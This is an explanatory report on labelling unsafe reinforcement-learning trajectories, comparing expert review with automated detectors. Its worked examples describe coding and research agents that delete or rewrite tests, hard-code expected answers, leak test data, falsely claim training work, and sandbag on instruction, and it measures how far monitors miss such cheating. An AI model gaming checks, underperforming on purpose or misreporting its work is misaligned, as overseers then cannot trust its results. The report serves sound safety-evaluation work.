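# Labelling unsafe trajectories in large reinforcement learning datasets: expert review, automated detectors and their combination

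## What a safety label is and why large datasets make it expensive

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The rule or model that chooses the agent's actions is the policy. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: what the agent saw, what it did and what followed. When the agent is a language model, people usually call this record a transcript. One training run can produce many thousands of trajectories, and a stored collection of them is a dataset.

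A safety label is a judgement of whether the behaviour in a trajectory, or in a single step of it, was unsafe. In expert review, a qualified person reads or watches the trajectory and labels it, which is slow and expensive. A detector labels trajectories automatically but makes mistakes. It can be a written rule, a trained classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or an activation probe (a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input instead of its text).

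### A car and a coding agent

In November 2019 OpenAI released a set of simulated robots for studying safe training (*Safety Gym*, 2019). A group at Peking University later rebuilt and extended it (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023). In one of its tasks, a small car on a floor has to reach a goal.

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation page, the car receives a reward of (D_last − D_now) × β at each step, where D_last and D_now are its distances from the goal at the previous and current steps, and β is a fixed scaling factor. The reward is therefore positive when the car drives towards the goal and negative when it drives away. Reaching the goal earns a bonus, and the goal then moves to a new random place. The attempt ends after 1,000 steps.

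The floor also has eight hazards, which are circles with no physical substance. The car can drive through them without changing its reward, but doing so changes a separate number, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei call the cost in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the original release. By default, the cost is 1 for every step on which the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The floor also holds one vase, meant to represent a fragile object, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. Even in a toy world, the designers had to decide what counted as unsafe, and they chose to leave vases out at this level of difficulty and count them only at the next.

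The coding agent works in a software repository. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the people who build the task take a bug that somebody has already fixed in a public project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and give the agent the bug report. The reward comes from running tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. An agent can earn that reward by repairing the program, but it may also be able to earn it by deleting or rewriting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or exiting early with a success status. These last three are reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking also happens outside training. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer whose assistant,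 faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file".

### Why the reward does not pick out the unsafe trajectories

*On-Policy Algorithms*, a page from the software library OmniSafe, reports results for many training algorithms after 10 million steps each. On the car task with eight hazards, PPO, a standard algorithm that optimizes only reward, averaged a reward of 33.4 and a cost of 58.1. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty on cost, which training raises or lowers to hold the average cost under a limit. The limit was 25, which allowed the car to spend about 2.5% of its steps in a hazard. PPO-Lagrangian averaged a reward of 13.3 and a cost of 21.7. Someone comparing only the rewards would choose the PPO policy, even though its average cost was more than twice the limit.

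In safe reinforcement learning, this limit is called a cost budget, the total of safety violations an episode may incur before it counts as unsafe. OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 42 around the reckless policy's average cost of 58, which suggests that some of its attempts stay well inside the budget. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that an attempt was either safe or unsafe. Algorithms designed to respect a budget can also exceed it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same episode length and limit of 25, and two of the constrained algorithms in its comparison earned better returns but never found a policy that stayed within the limit.

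Training on the reward minus a safety cost can still produce unsafe behaviour. OpenAI gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the car can earn the most by crashing often. Keeping reward and cost separate lets the designer choose an acceptable collision rate and have training find the fine that produces it, but somebody then has to count the collisions.

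The coding agent's tests check only the finished code. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, ran an automated review of its own training trajectories and found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them. Those trajectories passed the tests 47.3% of the time, against 60.0% for the model's trajectories overall. In a batch of 10,000, 369 trajectories would involve tampering, of which roughly 175 would earn the reward and 195 would not, so sorting the batch by reward would leave tampering in both groups. Another kind of misbehaviour, searching for a ready-made solution, appeared in 4.32% of trajectories, and these passed 72.3% of the time, well above the average. The automated reviewer may have mislabelled some trajectories, which would affect these figures. The team had also already closed several known loopholes in the environment, which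 it thinks is why trajectories with tampering passed less often.

Zhong and colleagues made the reward informative, but only on tasks built for the purpose. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, passed 76% of one set of altered repository tasks and 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems. On ordinary tasks, a pass does not show that the agent cheated, and Zhong and colleagues say that researchers then rely on costly manual inspection or unreliable judgements by language models.

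### What people do with the labels

The simplest use of a safety label is screening, which means dropping the flagged trajectories and training on the rest. This removes the bad examples but does not train the policy to avoid the behaviour. A penalty keeps the trajectory in training with a lower reward, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat it. The Qwen Team chose penalties for coding agents that searched for leaked solutions.

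When a detector flags a harmless trajectory, the effect also depends on how the label is used. Screening loses one good example, while a penalty teaches the policy to avoid something harmless. Under both uses, if the detector misses an unsafe trajectory, the policy trains on it as though nothing were wrong, and training reinforces the unsafe behaviour if the trajectory earned a high reward.

Labels can also be used to learn a cost function, so that software can compute the number that the car simulator provides automatically. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses the example of self-driving, where it is easy to reward a short journey but hard to specify every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. In its method, an evaluator watches a trajectory and then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. Every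 moment gets the label of its segment, and a classifier is trained on these labelled moments. In the ideal case, the classifier learns to treat a situation as unsafe if it appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

This will wrongly mark some safe situations as unsafe, such as a stretch of clear road that tends to come just before a crash. Given correct labels, and enough of them to cover every situation, the learned cost is provably never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within budget also keeps the true cost within budget. Real data will not meet those conditions exactly. Shorter segments reduce the number of safe situations marked unsafe, but they give the evaluator more work.

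### Fixed datasets and ongoing training

In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is complete before training starts, and the policy learns from stored trajectories without taking any actions of its own. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, including the car task and a driving simulator. Each trajectory records the state, action, reward and cost at every step. To label one, a researcher adds up its costs and compares the sum with the budget.

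Simulated robots are convenient for studying labelling errors because their labels are free and exact. An experimenter can hide most of the labels, or corrupt some, and then check the trained policy against the true ones. Liu and colleagues provide a tool that corrupts a chosen percentage of high-cost trajectories by rewriting their totals to show low cost and high reward. Outside a simulator, nothing keeps a running count of cost. For real driving, and for much of what a coding agent does, the label exists only after a person or an automated detector has judged the record.

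In online training, the policy changes its behaviour as it learns from the results of its actions, so new trajectories need labels before each update. Chirra and colleagues repeat a cycle in which the policy produces trajectories, the evaluator labels some of them, and the cost function and policy are both updated. They consider labelling every trajectory often infeasible, so they send one to the evaluator only if it contains enough situations that the evaluator has not yet seen.

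Even toy tasks produce many trajectories. One training run of one algorithm on one task, at ten million steps and 1,000 steps per attempt, produces 10,000. Labelling a fixed dataset is a finite job, and the share of unsafe trajectories stays the same throughout. During ongoing training, both that share and the kinds of misbehaviour change. The Qwen Team revises its list of suspicious patterns after every training interval because a stronger model may find exploits that the earlier one never tried.

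### Counting the mistakes

From here on, "positive" means unsafe. The literature has no shared convention. The Qwen Team calls an incorrect solution that passes the tests a false positive, so "positive" there means success at the task. A coding agent that deletes its tests and passes is a false positive in that usage, but a false negative in ours if a safety detector misses it. Chirra and colleagues also reverse our convention, coding a safe segment as 1 and an unsafe one as 0.

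Suppose that a detector labels 100 trajectories, of which 10 are truly unsafe.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Truly safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of trajectories that are unsafe, here 10%. Recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the detector labels unsafe, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe trajectories that it labels unsafe, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of trajectories labelled unsafe that truly are, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. Accuracy is a bad guide because this detector is right 89 times in 100, while one that labelled everything safe would be right 90 times without finding any unsafe trajectories.

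Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Writing r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If the base rate falls to 1%, the same detector's precision drops to 7.5%. Out of 10,000 trajectories, 100 are unsafe, and the detector flags 80 of them along with 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. A person checking the flags therefore reads about 13 trajectories for each unsafe one found.

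Published results often give only part of the table. Zhong and colleagues report that language-model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating attempts on short programming problems and 42–65% on the more complex repository tasks. These figures are recall, so they don't measure how often a monitor wrongly flags an honest agent. A monitor that flagged every agent would have 100% recall.

The row headed "truly unsafe" is itself uncertain, because outside a simulator the truth is usually an expert's opinion, and experts differ. Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), measures how far two reviewers agree beyond chance. Here p_o is the share of trajectories on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned their same number of unsafe labels at random. Two reviewers who each mark 10 of 100 trajectories unsafe would be expected to agree on 82% by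 chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

For this reason, raw percentages overstate reviewers' agreement, and even they are not always high. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of real sessions between developers and coding agents, two researchers agreed on how severe the damage was 71% of the time, with no correction for chance. A language-model judge matched their reconciled labels 64% of the time. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) reports kappa, comparing three people with the consensus of six automated coders on fifty transcripts. The automated consensus applied one of the codes to seven transcripts, while the three people, working separately, applied it to two, six and none. A detector's measured recall and precision will therefore depend heavily on whose labels are treated as correct.

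### The choice

People who hold a large dataset can have experts label every trajectory, or they can have detectors label every trajectory and experts check some of them. The experts usually check the flagged trajectories and an audit sample, which is drawn at random to measure labelling errors. Passing flagged trajectories to a person or a more expensive detector is called escalation. The Qwen Team describes human expert review as faithful to what people want and robust against gaming, but rules it out because it "cannot scale". The team used a language model to annotate user satisfaction in 125,528 trajectories of engineers working with a coding assistant.

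It would be possible, though slow, for people to read all of those trajectories. Assuming five minutes each, which is optimistic for long transcripts, the reading would take about 10,500 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work for one person. A team of twenty could finish in a few months. That might be acceptable for a fixed dataset, but ongoing training would have to pause at every round while people read the trajectories.

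## Writing the labelling rule and choosing what to label

Experts and detectors can share the work only if they apply the same definition of "unsafe". Two engineers might both object to a coding agent that weakens the checks on its own work, yet disagree about one that skipped a slow test and told the user so. A written labelling rule has to settle such cases before anyone labels thousands of trajectories. Its writers must also choose whether reviewers will judge whole trajectories, single steps or pairs of short clips. That choice affects how much work each label takes and how much a policy can learn from it.

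### From a vague idea to a written rule

A usable definition refers to things a reviewer can find in the record. For example, a reviewer can check whether the agent reported a passing test that it never ran, but would have to guess at intent to decide whether it tried to deceive the user. For the agent that weakens checks, the definition could be that it reduced the scrutiny of its own work without the user's permission.

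A decision procedure then breaks the definition into questions that every reviewer answers in the same order. Did a check, such as a test suite or a code review, apply to this work? Did the agent weaken that check? Had the user knowingly allowed it? The trajectory is unsafe only if the answers are yes, yes and no. The rule also needs rulings on recurring disputes. If the agent edited a test, reviewers consider whether the test still passes working code and fails broken code. Correcting faulty test data is therefore a repair, while deleting the failed assertion weakens the check. A user who wrote "just get it done" has not agreed to let the agent skip the review. Switching a check off counts as weakening it, even if the agent later restored it.

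Worked examples show reviewers where the boundaries between labels are. A clear case of unsafe behaviour would be an agent that removes the approval requirement from a project's main branch, merges its own code and then restores the requirement. A milder case would be an agent that skips the automatic checks when saving code to a side branch, where a person will still review it. Reviewers also need an example of safe behaviour in which a check blocked the agent and the agent fixed the code to pass it, because an example with no check would not help them tell a repair from an evasion. If a detector's instructions include these examples, the same trajectories cannot be used to test it.

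Some trajectories will remain arguable. Reviewers can mark these as a "tough call" alongside their verdict, but the term needs a narrow definition, such as a trajectory on which repeated judgements would split about evenly. Otherwise reviewers can use it to avoid any decision they find uncomfortable. The team can send tough calls to a second reviewer or leave them out of training.

A severity threshold picks out the worst of the unsafe trajectories. A trajectory can count as severe either for its consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live system, or for flagrant conduct, such as inventing an approval record. An honest misreading of a test result would not count as severe. If the record does not show what happened to the code afterwards, the reviewer should mark the case as not severe instead of guessing. This makes the severe labels more trustworthy, but the count of severe cases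 will probably be too low.

A language model can draft the labelling rule from a plain description and a few annotated transcripts, and people then correct the draft. It will still contain errors that only show up on real trajectories, so a language-model judge next applies it to about 100 random transcripts. The team reads the cases marked severe, compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on a small set, and rewrites the parts of the rule that caused errors. After several rounds, a second model reviews each remaining severe case by writing the best argument that the agent did nothing wrong and then deciding whether the verdict stands. People read the cases on which the two models disagree and revise the rule again.

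This procedure is better at removing false positives than at finding missed cases, because reviewers mostly read flagged trajectories. At the 3.69% rate of test tampering that the Qwen Team found in its own data, a random sample of 100 trajectories would contain about four examples, so the hand-labelled set also needs unsafe trajectories that people have deliberately searched for. Omissions are especially hard to label because a reviewer must read the whole transcript to establish that an agent never ran a required review, whereas a single line can show that it deleted a test.

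### Combining many steps into one label

A trajectory may contain hundreds of steps, so the rule needs a way to combine judgements of individual steps into one label. In *LPS-BENCH*, a benchmark of 570 simulated tasks for agents that use computer tools, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) count a trajectory as safe only if every planning and tool-calling step meets a criterion written for that task. In one task, the user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads", charged to the card used last time, but the account holds several cards and the request doesn't name the leads. The agent meets the criterion only if it notices such gaps before it tries to book, so a trajectory in which it guesses is unsafe even if the guess is correct.

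The criterion also depends on whether the user is honest or malicious. With an honest user, an agent is safe if it finishes the task with suitable precautions or stops to ask for confirmation. If the user is malicious, the agent must recognise the intent and refuse, or halt before doing any harm. Reviewers need to know which kind of user made the request, because finishing the task can be safe in one case and unsafe in the other. Chen and colleagues had language models draft each request, its simulated tools and its criterion, and experts approved the drafts or sent them back with comments.

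Runs that fail for technical reasons need a separate rule. Chen and colleagues exclude them only if no safety violation came first, since excluding every crashed run could hide unsafe acts. In a check of 216 trajectories, two people labelling independently agreed on 210, and the language-model judge matched them on 202 of those. The comparison left out the six the two people disagreed on, so it measures how well the judge handles clear cases.

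Longer trajectories are more likely to fail a rule that requires every step to be safe. If every step had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about 10% of ten-step trajectories and 95% of 300-step ones would be unsafe. The 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged safe rates of 29% with honest users and 32% with malicious ones, on tasks designed to expose unsafe behaviour. Screening with such a strict rule could leave little data to train on. A budget, like the one in the robot simulators, allows some small repeated violations, such as clipping the edge of a hazard, but it makes no sense for a single severe one, such as deleting a production database.

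### Trajectories, steps and clips

| Unit | What the reviewer does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | Reads or watches it and gives one verdict | One bit, with no indication of which step was at fault |
| Single step | Gives a verdict on every step | One bit per step, usable directly as a cost |
| Two short clips | Watches both and picks the safer one | An ordering of the two, with no line between safe and unsafe |

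A reviewer who applies an all-steps rule can stop at the first clear violation, but must check the whole trajectory before labelling it safe. For step labels, the reviewer must also decide where each violation begins and ends. Both kinds of label are yes-or-no verdicts, which Chirra and colleagues prefer to numerical scores because earlier research found that people give scores less consistently.

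Comparisons spare the reviewer from deciding how bad is too bad. A learner usually turns them into costs by assuming that the probability of a reviewer judging clip A safer than clip B is

1 / (1 + exp(C_A − C_B)),

where C_A and C_B are the total learned costs of the two clips. Training adjusts the cost of each step until these probabilities fit the reviewer's choices. If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the cost of every step leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot show where "unsafe" begins. The team needs some absolute labels to set that line, including for the filters trained from clip comparisons that a later section describes.

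Comparisons are also inefficient when unsafe behaviour is rare. If 2% of clips are unsafe, about 96% of random pairs contain two safe clips, and the reviewer's preference between them reveals little about safety. Short clips can omit relevant context. A clip of a coding agent deleting a directory looks the same whether or not the user asked for the deletion an hour earlier.

### Finding the steps responsible

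Learning step costs from trajectory labels requires credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. Chirra and colleagues call their method RLSF, for reinforcement learning from safety feedback. A neural network takes the situation and action at step t and outputs p_t, its estimate of the probability that the step is safe. A segment is safe only if all of its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is the product of the p_t. With y = 1 for a segment labelled safe and y = 0 for one labelled unsafe, the natural loss to minimise is

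L = −[ y Σ log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − Π p_t) ].

This loss is hard to use on long segments. Even if the network gives each of 500 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the product is below 1%, and with less confident estimates it is practically zero. When Chirra and colleagues trained with this loss, the gradients, which determine how to adjust the network, quickly vanished or exploded. They replaced log(1 − Π p_t) with Σ log(1 − p_t), which treats every step in an unsafe segment as unsafe. The new loss is never smaller than the original, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original.

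This turns the problem into classifying single steps with noisy labels, because the safe steps in an unsafe segment get the wrong one. With enough data, the best estimate for a situation is

p = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where n_safe and n_unsafe count its appearances in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot must drive in circles without crossing two lines, and it crosses one in 100 of 400 attempts. It passes through the middle of the course once per attempt, so p there is 300/400, or 0.75, and the cost is 0. It goes beyond a line only in unsafe attempts, so p beyond the lines is 0 and the cost is 1. If a more reckless policy crossed a line in 300 of the 400 attempts, p in the middle would fall to 0.25, and the network would learn to label the middle as unsafe too.

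Chirra and colleagues avoided trajectory labels in their driving simulator because an untrained driving policy was so unsafe that the evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe. They used step labels there and in the tasks with small obstacles, which a robot touches only briefly.

RLSF worked well with one label per trajectory on several tasks that limit a robot's position or speed. On Walker2d, in which a two-legged robot must stay below a speed limit, it averaged a reward of 2,783 and broke the limit on 0.05% of steps. PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost, earned 2,947 in its best run, with violations on 0.16% of steps. On a task with a circling car, RLSF earned only 9.4 against PPO-Lagrangian's 14.3, probably because the learned cost treated too many safe states as unsafe. With step labels, RLSF earned 24.3 against 27.4 on the task of driving a car to a goal, and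 both methods slightly exceeded the cost limit of 40. In three road scenarios, also with step labels, RLSF had about as many violations as PPO-Lagrangian and far fewer than PPO.

Labelling every step by hand would have taken a long time. The car's goal task used about 3,870 labelled trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or 3.9 million labels. At one second per label, a reviewer would have needed more than 1,000 hours, although marking only the start and end of each violation could save time. The circling car needed one label per trajectory, or about 1,060 in total.

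A script supplied every label in these experiments, so they do not show how a reviewer's mistakes would affect RLSF. Because the learned cost follows the majority of a situation's labels, it should still be correct when some violations are missed. But if reviewers or a detector missed one kind of violation more than half the time, the network would learn to treat that kind as safe.

### Asking only about unfamiliar trajectories

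RLSF queries the evaluator only about trajectories with enough novel situations. It converts each situation into a short binary code by multiplying its measurements by a random matrix and keeping only the signs of the results. Similar situations tend to share a code, and a situation is novel if its code has not appeared in any trajectory already shown to the evaluator. Queries become less frequent as the policy encounters fewer novel situations, so nobody has to set a schedule in advance.

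Chirra and colleagues compared this novelty rule with choosing trajectories at random and with choosing those on which the network was least certain. Averaged over three runs, the novelty rule led to better results with about 1,950 queries than the alternatives did with 2,000. They found that the network was less accurate on novel trajectories, which supports labelling them. In most tasks the evaluator saw a few thousand trajectories out of the tens of thousands that a policy typically generated.

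The rule uses situations but not actions, because including actions made the results worse. A dangerous new action in a familiar situation would therefore not trigger a query by itself. The rule would also be hard to apply to coding agents, since almost every transcript contains text that no reviewer has seen before. The transcripts would first have to be grouped by what the agent did.

### When the budget is unknown too

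RLSF assumes that the learner knows how much cost is acceptable. TraCeS (Low and Kumar, 2025) removes this assumption. The learner receives only one bit for each labelled trajectory or part of one, and sees neither the costs nor the budget.

The safety model estimates P_t, the probability that the trajectory is still safe after step t, and scores the step as P_t / P_(t−1). A step that leaves the probability at 0.9 scores 1, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.45 scores 0.5. Multiplying the scores cancels the intermediate probabilities and leaves the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. Training fits this probability to the label. No score can exceed 1, because later good behaviour cannot undo an earlier violation.

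The scores must depend on history, because with a budget of 25 violations the twenty-sixth matters more than the first. A neural network therefore keeps a summary vector, a short list of numbers that it updates at every step from the situation, the action and the previous summary. Another part of the network, the decoder, compares the summaries before and after the step and outputs the logarithm of the score. The policy also receives the summary, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. Training maximises reward while keeping the expected sum of the log scores, discounted over time, above log 0.9. The aim is to keep at least 90% of trajectories safe.

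Low and Kumar train on a product of step probabilities, as Chirra and colleagues did with a loss they had to abandon. It may work for Low and Kumar because their scores depend on history and because they first trained the safety model to about 95% accuracy on the stored trajectories that Liu and colleagues published.

On all 12 simulated tasks, the average cost of the TraCeS policies stayed within the budget of 25. On 11 of them, their reward was 79% to 99% of that of PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true costs and budget. On the twelfth, their reward was higher, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget. Low and Kumar also ran RLSF, with the true budget, on eight of the tasks. TraCeS used fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF on six of these. On Walker2d, it used about 5,700, compared with 15,200 for RLSF, but its reward was also lower (2,211 compared with 2,798). A script again supplied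 all the labels, and these counts may exclude the ones used for initial training.

The inferred cost typically peaks just after the running total reaches the budget of 25, with smaller spikes near other violations. A low step score therefore marks the step that pushed the trajectory over the budget, and many earlier steps may have been just as unsafe. The scores are useful for keeping a policy within a budget, but someone who read them as a list of unsafe steps would miss much of the unsafe behaviour.

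### Asking a detector to point to the step

RLSF depends on similar situations recurring across many trajectories, which happens often with a robot on a small floor but rarely in a software project. For language-model agents, one alternative is to have a detector read the transcript and point to the unsafe steps directly. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch* with HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts in which agents cheat at least once while working on machine-learning research tasks. For example, an agent might add the test data to its training data or change the scoring program to keep only its best result.

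In 41 transcripts, the agent had cheated on its own. For the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands into a real transcript and adjusted the later outputs to match. The median transcript has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of cheating commands is one. The detector must return the numbers of the cheating commands. Li and colleagues score it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which are calculated here over commands within a transcript instead of trajectories within a dataset. They calculate all three measures for each transcript and then average them across transcripts.

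| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Even for Claude Opus 5, about 30% of the commands it flagged in an average transcript were innocent, and it missed about 27% of the cheating ones. The comparison between models needs some care because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the natural cases, so any cheating it overlooked is absent from the benchmark. Every transcript contains cheating, so the results don't include a false positive rate for honest agents.

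Detectors with these scores may still do better at labelling whole trajectories. If a transcript contains one cheating command and the detector flags only the command before it, the detector's F1 is zero, but the trajectory label is still correct. Used as a step label, the same flag would penalise an innocent command instead of the cheating one.

With detectors at this level, it is safer to use their classification of the whole trajectory as the label and have a reviewer check the commands they flag as evidence. Penalising a whole trajectory also discourages its honest steps, but similar steps will appear in unpenalised trajectories, which should offset some of the damage. Automatic step labels are more dependable for acts that can be identified exactly by a written rule, such as a command that deletes a test file.

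## Costing an expert review of every trajectory

A full expert review costs

cost = N × k × (m / 60) × w + T + A,

where N is the number of trajectories, k the number of people who review each one, m the minutes per review and w the hourly wage. T is the cost of training the reviewers, and A is the cost of adjudication, which means settling the cases on which they disagree.

The examples from here on use an invented dataset of 1,000,000 trajectories and assume ten minutes per review and a wage of $60 an hour. Reviewing every trajectory once would take about 167,000 hours, which is a year's work for 88 people. It would cost $10 million, or $10 per trajectory.

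Training all 88 reviewers for a week would add only about $210,000. A second reviewer for every trajectory would add another $10 million. If the two reviewers disagree on 20% of trajectories and a third person spends ten minutes on each of those, adjudication would add $2 million. The total would then be about $22 million, excluding training.

### Published review times and pay

Published review times range from under two minutes to 20 hours. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated tasks in which a language model played a user who pressed the agent to overstep its authority. Four students with a background in AI checked the automated safety verdicts on 160 trajectories, with two students labelling each one. Each student worked for two hours at $35 an hour. If they split the work evenly, each label took 1.5 minutes and cost less than a dollar. Each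 trajectory had only four exchanges, and the students had a summary of what the agent was allowed to do.

At the other extreme, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label every step taken by agents operating a desktop computer. An annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 16 hours each. The labels recorded which subgoal a step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it, but not whether the step was safe. A single safety verdict per trajectory should take less time.

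| Basis | Hours for 1,000,000 trajectories | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 10 minutes, $60 an hour, one reviewer | 167,000 | $10 million |
| The same, with two reviewers and a third for the 20% in dispute | 367,000 | $22 million |
| Pace and pay in Jia and colleagues | 25,000 | $0.9 million |
| Pace in Wang, Zhang and colleagues, at $60 an hour | 16 million | $1 billion |

Ten minutes is therefore plausible for a trajectory of moderate length, but not for a long one. The median transcript in HackBench, the set of cheating research agents described earlier, has more than a million characters. Reading all of it at an ordinary pace would take about 12 hours, so a reviewer with ten minutes would have to skim. Anyone budgeting for a review should start by timing a few dozen trajectories from their own dataset.

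The wage is also uncertain. Reviewing a coding agent's work requires someone who can read the code, and $35 an hour may not be enough to hire such a person. Some published labels look free because the cost was covered by the labellers' salaries or stipends. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students worked as part of their funded research, without separate payment, to label 931 trajectories of agents using phone apps.

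Language-model judges are much cheaper. The most expensive one that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried cost about $250 for all 305 tasks, or 82 cents each. At $60 an hour, the human labels would have cost nearly $1,000 per task.

### An early attempt to hand over the work

The labour problem predates language-model agents. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted to train agents without a single catastrophe. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari video games and blocked any action that would have been catastrophic. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

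The human oversight lasted four hours. When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. In the same comparison, a standard reinforcement learning agent failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience.

Saunders and colleagues extrapolated from these experiments to harder environments and concluded that their implementation would need an infeasible amount of human labour. In a shorter version of the paper, they described having a person ready to intervene at all times as "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

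This kind of oversight is especially expensive when catastrophes are rare, because the classifier needs examples of them and the person has to watch everything in between. If an agent attempted one catastrophic action per minute, four hours of watching would produce 240 examples. If it attempted one per day, collecting the same number would take 240 days of watching around the clock.

That estimate applied to classifiers that had to learn what a catastrophe was from one person's decisions. A current language model can follow a written rule without that training, so the 2017 conclusion does not apply directly to coding agents. Teams still need people to measure how often the model applies the rule correctly.

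Robotics researchers have continued to use human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the policy a negative reward when a person takes control. The takeover therefore also serves as a safety label and adds no reviewing time. But in most such systems, the operator must still watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives that decision to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a backup.

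### A dataset that people reviewed in part

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was using language-model monitors to look for cheating in its tests, but had no labelled transcripts to check the monitors against. So it built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. The dataset focuses mainly on reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

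| Part of MALT | Transcripts | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that arose without prompting | 171 | Yes |
| Misbehaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | Yes |
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

Contractors and METR employees reviewed 2,690 transcripts, about a quarter of the total. At the assumed $10 each, reviewing the other 8,229 would have cost about $82,000 and taken almost 1,400 hours.

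METR searched for natural cases of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having a language model classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every case before it entered the dataset. This produced 103 examples. In one, the agent had to make a training script run faster but submitted the original model as though it had trained it.

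METR also searched for natural sandbagging but found no clear cases, although 32 transcripts show a model giving up with plenty of resources left. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, for example by sabotaging its answers or by refusing tasks on a pretext. The model's written reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so METR had another model remove the mentions. It processed the reasoning in all the other transcripts the same way, to avoid introducing a difference between the two groups. A manual check of 100 transcripts found no incorrect edits.

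### What the unreviewed part may contain

METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign transcripts are mislabelled, which would mean about 490 transcripts contain some undetected misbehaviour. The reviewed part contains 171 natural cases, so on this estimate METR's searches and reviews found about a quarter of the natural cases in the dataset, although many of the missed ones could be mild.

The 6% figure is uncertain. METR based it on the reviewed transcripts, but 988 of the 1,014 confirmed benign ones came from two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those models produced only four of the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts, and most of the unreviewed transcripts came from older models. The error rate measured on the reviewed transcripts may therefore be too high or too low for the unreviewed ones.

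Auditing a random sample of the unreviewed transcripts would give a better estimate of the number of undetected cases. Reading 500 would cost about $5,000 at the assumed rate. If 6% of the unreviewed transcripts were undetected cases, the sample would contain about 30 of them, enough to estimate the true percentage as between roughly 4% and 8%.

### How the monitors scored

METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. It split each one into chunks, attached the first five messages to every chunk as context, and prompted the monitor for a score from 0 to 10. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen benign transcript, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

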